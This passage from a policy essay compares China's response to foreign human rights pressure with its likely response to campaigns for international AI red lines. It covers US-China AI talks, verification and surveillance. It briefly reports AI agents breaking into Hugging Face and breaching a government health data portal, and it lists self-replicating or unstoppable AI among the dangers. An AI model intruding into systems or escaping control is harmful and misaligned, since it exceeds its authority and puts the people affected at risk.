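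**One rival explanation is that Western governments applied pressure inconsistently**, and they plainly did. The trials of December 1998 came after the Americans and Europeans had dropped that year's resolution, and a credible threat to bring it back might have prevented some of them. The European arms embargo, in place since 1989, is a test of steadier pressure. When European governments considered lifting it in 2004 and 2005, they urged Beijing to free people still in prison over the 1989 protests and to ratify the covenant on civil and political rights, but Beijing did not ratify it.

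The arms embargo is a weak penalty, because China could buy weapons from Russia and increasingly make its own. The American import ban on Xinjiang goods is stronger, but labour transfers still rose in its first full year. More consistent pressure could probably have won more prisoner releases, but these cases give little reason to think it would have changed the policies behind the arrests.

Terman's work suggests instead that pressure failed because the wrong governments applied it. Kazakhstan, Germany and the developing countries in the test-ban talks all won something from Beijing, but they also asked for less. Kazakhstan wanted China to let some people leave, while Washington wanted it to dismantle a system of detention. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021), by Terman and Joonbum Byun, finds that governments choose their criticisms partly by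 how sensitive a subject is for the target, and are more willing to criticise partners on some subjects than on others. This helps explain why friendship and smaller demands go together. A friendly government's success may therefore be due to the friendship, the easier demand or both.

**There was no domestic partner.** No independent group in China brought about the test moratorium or the shift on Darfur, which fits Murdie and Davis's finding that outside pressure can work without local organisations. The arrests of July 2015 showed that outside pressure and local organisations together are not always enough.

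Partners matter more for work that continues after a policy is announced. Fengshi Wu's thesis, *Double-Mobilization*, found that foreign environmental groups built strong networks in Chinese nature conservation because local groups were well connected and local governments had some freedom to cooperate. Similar networks on HIV/AIDS remained limited, although the treatment campaign largely succeeded. The most useful partners may have been inside the state, such as health officials who wanted expert advice or diplomats who worried about China's isolation. In *New Frontiers In China's Third Sector Development*, Noakes advises campaigners to choose subjects already on the government's agenda and to bring technical knowledge. This advice is useful to an organisation trying to improve health care, but not to one trying to free a political prisoner.

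**The demands threatened Party rule.** The best test of this explanation is the period before the 2008 Olympics, when China faced two different demands with the same leaders, the same power and the same desire for a successful Games. Over Darfur, Beijing put pressure on Sudan's government, which was friendly to it, and sent engineers. After protests spread across Tibet in March 2008, foreign leaders asked Beijing to show restraint and talk to the Dalai Lama, and demonstrators disrupted the Olympic torch relay in London and Paris. Beijing agreed to meet the Dalai Lama's envoys, but the talks produced nothing and the security forces kept making arrests.

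Foreign pressure was not identical in the two cases, and a foreign war is easier to compromise on than unrest at home. The two UN covenants allow a comparison within China, because the same governments asked Beijing to accept both in the same years. Beijing ratified the one that deals mainly with living standards, except for the right to independent unions, but has never ratified the one that protects free speech and elections.

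Beijing also made this distinction in its response to AIDS. From 2003 it offered poor patients free treatment, as foreign experts had urged. Many villagers in Henan province had caught the virus by selling blood at unsafe collection stations, some run by officials. The authorities still harassed people who investigated the scandal or demanded that those officials be punished.

At the UN, too, China's response to demands depended on what they implied for its own rule. In 2011 it voted for an arms embargo on Libya, sanctions on Libyan officials and an investigation by the International Criminal Court. According to Roth, Beijing used to let such resolutions pass if the abuses did not resemble its own too closely and the government concerned did not recognise Taiwan.

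The releases of Wei and Wang look like exceptions, since both men had openly challenged the Party. But exile ended most of their influence inside China, and neither release made it easier for anyone else to organise. The end of "re-education through labour", which let police detain people for up to four years without trial, is harder to explain. Foreign critics had condemned the system for decades, and the Party had used it against Falun Gong and people who petitioned the government. The legislature abolished it in 2013, after the detention of a rape victim's mother caused an outcry in China. The Party can evidently give up a tool of repression, at least when people at home object and the police have other tools.

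We need to decide what counts as a threat before looking at the result, or the reasoning is circular. A reasonable test is whether meeting a demand would let people organise, publish or judge officials independently of the Party. By that test, Beijing has resisted threatening demands both when it was weak and when it was strong, and whether or not the campaigners had partners in China. The test is much less useful for predicting which demands will succeed. A cap on carbon emissions would not have let anyone organise against the Party, but Beijing refused it because it expected slower growth. When Beijing did give way to foreigners, it usually also had something to gain, such as a summit, a successful Olympics or the good opinion of developing countries.

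## What the record predicts for campaigns for AI red lines

Campaigners for AI red lines want the Chinese government to accept limits that would also bind other governments. Some of these limits would take away tools the Communist Party uses to stay in power. Others would protect China from dangers its own officials have written about. The human rights record is a much poorer guide to how Beijing will respond to the protective limits.

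### The Global Call

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 people signed at first, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. More than 300 have now signed, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz, former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The chief executives of those three companies did not sign at the launch.

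Several signatories work in China. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar who has advised the government on AI, both teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu, runs a research institute there. Yi Zeng heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which signed as an organisation. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also signed, as did Z.ai, a leading developer that the US government restricts from buying American technology. None of them can commit the Chinese government, but it is hard to imagine Chinese institutions of this standing signing a foreign appeal about Xinjiang.

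The list also includes Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and a Taiwanese research organisation. Beijing has held up other groups' UN accreditation over much smaller references to Taiwan, so it could use these names as an excuse not to engage.

The organisers have not settled on particular red lines, which they leave to scientists and diplomats. Their examples include bans on:

- letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons;
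- AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction;
- systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without permission, or that people cannot switch off;
- weapons that kill without meaningful human control;
- the uncontrolled release of AI systems able to attack critical infrastructure;
- mass surveillance and social scoring, in which officials rate citizens' behaviour and reward or punish them for it.

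They want a treaty that combines a list of prohibitions with checks that outsiders can audit and an independent body to oversee them.

### The 2026 deadline

The organisers' own timetable was too slow to meet their demand. They hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at an AI summit in India in February 2026, consult on them at a UN meeting in July, and by the end of the year start a General Assembly resolution or issue a ministerial statement opening the way to negotiations. Even if all of this had happened, governments would have ended 2026 with plans to negotiate a treaty but no enforceable agreement.

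Five weeks before the campaign's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common ways to verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he wanted a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. If it took the full year, the framework would miss the campaign's deadline by about eleven months. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and scheduled the second for May 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*.

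The campaign gained a prominent supporter in September, when Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called at the Human Rights Council for international red lines on AI, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also asked for independent verification, according to *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (Arete News, 2026). His support may not help much in Beijing, because he has criticised China over Xinjiang and Chinese diplomats have more practice at defeating Western proposals in the Council than almost anywhere else.

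Autonomous weapons are the only example on the campaign's list that diplomats have discussed for more than a decade. In November 2026 seven countries proposed starting negotiations on rules for them, though no big military power led the proposal. The conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The talks take place under a convention whose 128 parties can each block a decision, just as Greece could block an EU statement on China.

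### What Beijing has said and signed

Chinese officials have been far more willing to discuss limits on AI than limits on detention. None of the steps in this table is legally binding.

| Date | Occasion | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | UN talks on autonomous weapons | Supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them |
| November 2021 | UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI | Joins other members in adopting a text against social scoring and mass surveillance |
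| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Wants AI to stay under human control and every country to have an equal right to develop it |
| December 2023 | General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstains; 152 countries vote for it and 4 against |
| November 2024 | Meeting of Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden in Peru | Agrees that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
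| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Proposes a world AI cooperation organisation, with its headquarters in Shanghai |
| September 2026 | Xi's state visit to Washington | Agrees to an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |

Xi announced the 2023 initiative at a forum for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It endorses testing AI systems according to their level of risk and building systems that people can review, monitor and trace. A Western safety researcher could agree with all of this. But the initiative also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, forming exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions. The last two objections are plainly about American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The sovereignty argument was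 part of China's AI diplomacy from the start.

Premier Li Qiang presented China's 2025 AI action plan in Shanghai, about five weeks before Xi announced his broader Global Governance Initiative. The plan covers risk testing and sharing information about threats, but it mostly aims to spread technology, train people and set standards, and it lists no prohibitions. Many poorer countries want what it offers. If the organisation China has proposed gives them computing power and training, they will also have a reason to side with Beijing when governments argue over the wording of a red line.

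China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons while defining them so narrowly that the ban would hardly affect any army. In a 2018 paper, Chinese diplomats described a lethal weapon that operates without human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can learn beyond what its makers expect. This description excludes a drone that picks its own targets if a commander can recall it. In 2023 China abstained even on a resolution that mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. At the Geneva conference in 2026, activists mostly blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result. When any party can block an agreement, a government with doubts can often let others object.

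The 2024 nuclear statement is the closest thing to a red line that China has accepted from the United States. Both governments published it, and the campaign's organisers cite it as a principle the two have already agreed on. It has no inspections or penalties, and Beijing probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since few leaders would want a machine to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

The organisers are less careful with some of their other evidence. They say political leaders including Li Qiang and the US vice-president, JD Vance, have voiced support for binding international guardrails. Li has called for global rules on AI, but Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

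### The talks with Washington

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. More senior officials lead the 2026 talks, which are more closely tied to trade. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who also negotiate on tariffs, held the first session during trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. At the end of Xi's visit, the two governments announced further talks and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Officials later set the next session for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN).

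The two governments describe these agreements differently. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use this wording. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

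That difference hardly matters, but a later difference between the American and Chinese accounts does. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention military operations. Xi may well have agreed in private, but until Beijing says so publicly, campaigners cannot hold it to this promise the way they could hold it to the nuclear statement.

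The incident channel is the most practical result so far. In 2026 hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents ran on OpenAI's models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If a similar breach hit a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Neither government had published a definition of an incident before the Shenzhen meeting.

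A communication channel between governments also works only if both are willing to use it. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Bessent wants the talks to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has also raised AI agents that escape control and the spread of biological and cyber weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Gilad Abiri's opinion piece on the website of the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Chinese editors can evidently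 publish proposals for new duties on AI companies, though publishing proposals to limit police surveillance would be much riskier.

### Two classes of red line

The Chinese government has usually refused demands that would let people organise, publish or judge officials independently of the Party. A real ban on mass surveillance would let them do so, because police use cameras, phone data and software to find petitioners before they reach Beijing and to stop protests before they grow. The government also jails people for trying to meet diplomats, and it is unlikely to give up the tools it uses to find them.

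The campaign's organisers point out that UNESCO's members have already accepted a text against mass surveillance and social scoring. But when the Chinese government joined that consensus, Human Rights Watch had already shown that police in Xinjiang were using a computer platform to combine data from checkpoints, cameras and phones and pick out people to investigate. On the four-level scale, joining was a change in words. It was easy for Beijing because UNESCO cannot punish anyone and the government can say that its cameras protect the public.

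A ban on social scoring may be easier to negotiate. China's social credit system consists mostly of blacklists, such as those of people who ignore court judgments, and does not assign each citizen a single score. Beijing could therefore accept a narrow ban on scoring by AI without closing any of those lists. The ban would look like progress in a treaty, but it would not help a lawyer whom the police are following.

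The second class covers dangers that Beijing also fears. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee published an AI safety framework that lists risks including help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and systems that escape human control. An epidemic started with an AI system's help would kill Chinese people too. The Party would also be unable to control a system that escaped human control, so its wish to stay in power is a reason to accept limits on such systems.

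The human rights record does not predict whether Beijing will accept this second class of demands. It contains few of them, and Beijing has never agreed to a demand just because it left the Party's power alone. In the closest case, the nuclear test ban, Beijing signed the treaty under pressure from developing countries, probably after finishing the tests it most needed.

"Human control" may also mean different things to the two sides. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots and similar services to uphold "core socialist values", so officials use some of the same tools to keep AI safe and to control its political content. A campaigner who praises China's strict testing of AI models may also be praising censorship.

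Autonomous weapons and cyberattacks belong to neither class. Limits on them would restrict China's army and intelligence services, but would not help anyone organise against the Party. Beijing's response to such limits will probably depend on what it expects the American armed forces to do.

Mass surveillance is already becoming less prominent in the campaign. The organisers held six workshops in five countries, and the same six risks came up at every one: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. Surveillance was not among them. The organisers list no Chinese officials among the participants, so there is no sign they dropped the subject to please Beijing. But Noakes found that foreign campaigns in China often drifted towards aims the government could accept, and this one could do the same.

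Leaving police surveillance out of a treaty on biological weapons and loss of control may be justified, because the treaty could save a great many lives and demanding an end to such surveillance might prevent agreement. But if the treaty claims to cover unacceptable uses of AI, the omission would suggest that surveillance is allowed. Beijing could then tell its critics that the world has considered the matter and left it to each country.

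### What each mechanism predicts

This table applies the mechanisms from the human rights campaigns to AI. The predictions have a deadline of the end of 2030 so that they can be proved wrong.

| Mechanism | What happened in human rights | Do the conditions hold for AI? | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting Party rule | Beijing refused demands that would free people to organise | Yes for surveillance; no for nuclear launch or biological weapons | China accepts no binding limit on its own police's use of AI | Beijing lets outsiders check how its police use AI |
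| Economic retaliation | Critics lost sales, summits and aircraft orders | Partly: China can withhold minerals, but needs foreign chips | Beijing punishes those who single out its surveillance, but not those who propose limits for everyone | Beijing cuts trade with a country for proposing a universal limit |
| Friendly majorities | China won the vote on Xinjiang by 19 to 17 | Yes: many countries want Chinese technology and training | UN texts on AI stress development and sovereignty and do not criticise China by name | A UN body adopts a resolution criticising China's use of AI |
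| Sovereignty argument | Beijing called criticism interference | Yes for use at home; weaker for harm that crosses borders | Beijing objects more to inspections than to the limits themselves | Beijing lets foreign inspectors into its main AI data centres |
| Control of domestic groups | Police jailed lawyers and activists | Partly: scientists have access to officials, but no independence | Chinese scientists help to write limits but do not publicly report breaches | Employees of a Chinese lab expose a breach and keep their jobs |
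| Tactical concessions | Prisoners went free around summits | Yes: the AI agreements of 2026 came from summits | China and the United States agree on more talks and statements, without inspections | They agree on a limit with inspections |
| Threats that cost the sender too much | Clinton gave up his threat over trade status | Yes: American companies want to sell chips, and many controls are already in force | Chip controls slow Chinese developers but win no limits | Beijing accepts a limit in return for chips |
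| Pressure on companies | Importers left Xinjiang while the state's policy continued | Partly: Chinese developers want foreign customers | Chinese companies meet foreign safety rules abroad before Beijing accepts a treaty | Most of them give up those markets instead |

The prediction about police surveillance is the safest, since Beijing has refused comparable demands for more than 35 years. The prediction about tactical concessions is also fairly safe but less informative, because two rivals who knew nothing of this history might also start with talks and a hotline. The prediction about inspections is much less certain, and more depends on it, because an agreement to stop training a dangerous system does little good if nobody can tell whether the training has stopped.

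If Beijing accepted binding limits on surveillance but refused them on biological weapons, the table's predictions for both would be wrong, and the protection of Party rule would also be the wrong explanation for much of the human rights record.

### Why AI may be different

A human rights demand asks China to change while its critics stay as they are. An AI limit would bind the Americans too, which gives Beijing a reason to want it that has nothing to do with pleasing foreigners. Let *D* be the value to Beijing of removing a danger, which it gets only if the United States also complies. Let *C* be what China gives up, *r* the chance that the Americans cheat, *A* the damage to China if they do, and *V* the cost of letting inspectors in. Beijing has a reason to accept if

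(1 − *r*) × *D* > *C* + *r* × *A* + *V*.

Beijing sees no danger that freeing dissidents would remove, so *D* is zero for that demand and only outside pressure can change its decision. For AI, *D* could be large. In an invented example, *D* is 10, *C* is 2 and *A* is 20. Without inspections, if Beijing sees a 30 per cent chance of American cheating, it gains 7, loses 8 and should refuse. If inspections add 3 to its losses but reduce that chance to 10 per cent, it gains 9, loses 7 and should accept. If they add 6 instead, it loses 10 and should refuse.

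The nuclear statement fits this reasoning. Neither side gains much by secretly giving a machine authority to launch, so Beijing could agree without inspections. But a secret lead in advanced AI models could be worth a great deal, so a written promise alone would reassure nobody.

China has accepted foreign inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have visited its chemical plants and military sites hundreds of times since 1997. The Chinese government agreed to this despite its distrust of Western governments because the convention applied the same rules to those governments and had nothing to do with how China treats its critics. Data centres are harder to inspect than chemical plants because the same computers can run a dangerous experiment, a company's secret product or a police database. If inspectors had to see what the computers were doing, Beijing could start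 to see a limit in the second class as one in the first.

The AI campaign has another advantage in the support of some Chinese scientists, who can explain a danger to officials who would ignore Amnesty International. Some of the Chinese scientists who signed the Global Call had already signed a joint statement with Western colleagues in 2024 calling for bans on AI systems that copy themselves, seek power or launch cyberattacks on their own.

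In at least one case, that kind of agreement among scientists came before a change in Chinese law. In November 2018 the biologist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned him within days, a court later sentenced him to three years in prison, and since 2021 it has been a crime in China to implant an edited human embryo. Foreign scientists objected too, but nobody had to threaten Beijing. However, edited babies offered China no advantage over the United States, and officials will find it harder to restrain companies they are counting on to catch up with American ones.

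### Why the old pattern could return

Rivalry between China and the United States has interrupted earlier talks on dangers they share. In August 2022 Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The talks resumed that November. In July 2024 Beijing broke off talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue could be even easier to interrupt, because the officials in charge of it also handle tariffs and chips.

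The rivalry produced a new dispute on 16 November 2026, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, when the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The meeting still went ahead, so both governments can keep chip disputes separate from their talks for at least a week. But officials in Beijing who suspect that "AI safety" is a euphemism for keeping China behind can cite Bessent, who said after the meeting that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

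Distrust may also lead both governments to prefer an agreement that neither can check. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre might learn how far behind China is, or which banned chips it has bought. Washington would likewise worry about what Chinese inspectors might learn in American data centres.

Covid-19 is the most worrying precedent, because Beijing feared the virus as much as anyone. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. When Australia called for an international inquiry, Beijing restricted imports from Australia. In 2021 a team organised by the World Health Organization visited Wuhan but did not get all the patient data it asked for, and Beijing rejected the organisation's plan for a second phase, which included audits of laboratories. Neither the shared danger nor the participation of Chinese scientists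 in the research made the government willing to let foreigners find out whether it was to blame.

An accident at a Chinese AI lab would put officials in a similar position. They might want to warn Washington quickly while hiding the accident from the Chinese public. An incident channel would let them do both, since the warning can stay secret. That secrecy also means campaigners may never learn whether the channel works.

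### If Washington refuses limits

The strongest opposition to international limits on AI has come from the United States. In September 2025, two days after the launch of the Global Call, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' efforts to govern AI centrally. In July, the administration had complained in its AI Action Plan that too many international efforts promoted burdensome rules or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. The Chinese signatures on the Global Call make it more acceptable to the Chinese government, but they also make the US government more suspicious of it.

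Trump's position has softened a little. In September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He did not say which ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump agreed to talk because he is confident that America is ahead. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

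Beijing had to lobby dozens of governments to avoid a debate on Xinjiang, but it may be able to avoid a binding AI treaty just by waiting for the United States to reject it. In the inequality above, an American government that openly rejects a limit makes *r* equal to 1. Beijing would then gain nothing by signing and would give the Americans a lead, so it should refuse however much it fears the danger.

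Beijing's officials can call for UN rules on AI at no risk because they expect Washington to reject them, so it is hard to tell whether they mean it. In the test-ban talks, Beijing did not have to decide whether to commit until the Americans accepted the strict ban that Chinese negotiators had been demanding. Beijing could face a similar choice on AI if Washington offered to write one of Beijing's own proposals, such as keeping AI under human control, into an agreement with inspections.

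A campaign that pressures China alone would be in a weaker position than the human rights campaigns were. Western governments that criticised torture in Chinese prisons had at least signed treaties against torture themselves. An American diplomat who asks China to stop developing a dangerous system that American companies are free to build has no such treaty to cite. Beijing's complaint about double standards would then be correct, and many of the governments that abstained over Xinjiang would probably agree.

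Other governments could agree on red lines without the United States or China. The organisers suggest a "coalition of the willing" and point to the treaty banning landmines, which most countries joined although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. That treaty helped make landmines disreputable and saved lives in the countries that joined. The comparison is less encouraging for AI, because most of the developers that could build the most dangerous systems are in the United States and China, the two countries most likely to stay out. A coalition could still refuse to buy systems that break its rules, as the United States does with goods from Xinjiang under its import ban. Chinese and American companies would then have to decide whether to comply in order to sell to its members.

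Beijing could also limit its own companies without a treaty. The loss of control over AI that it fears could start in a Chinese lab, and Chinese law can address that risk whatever Washington does. For some dangers, campaigners might get further by helping Chinese officials write and enforce domestic rules than by asking China to sign a treaty. But they would have to take Beijing's word that companies were complying, and Washington would be unlikely to restrain its own labs on that basis.

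Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Campaigners could learn from whether the two governments put the pledge Bessent described into a joint text, as Biden and Xi did with nuclear weapons.
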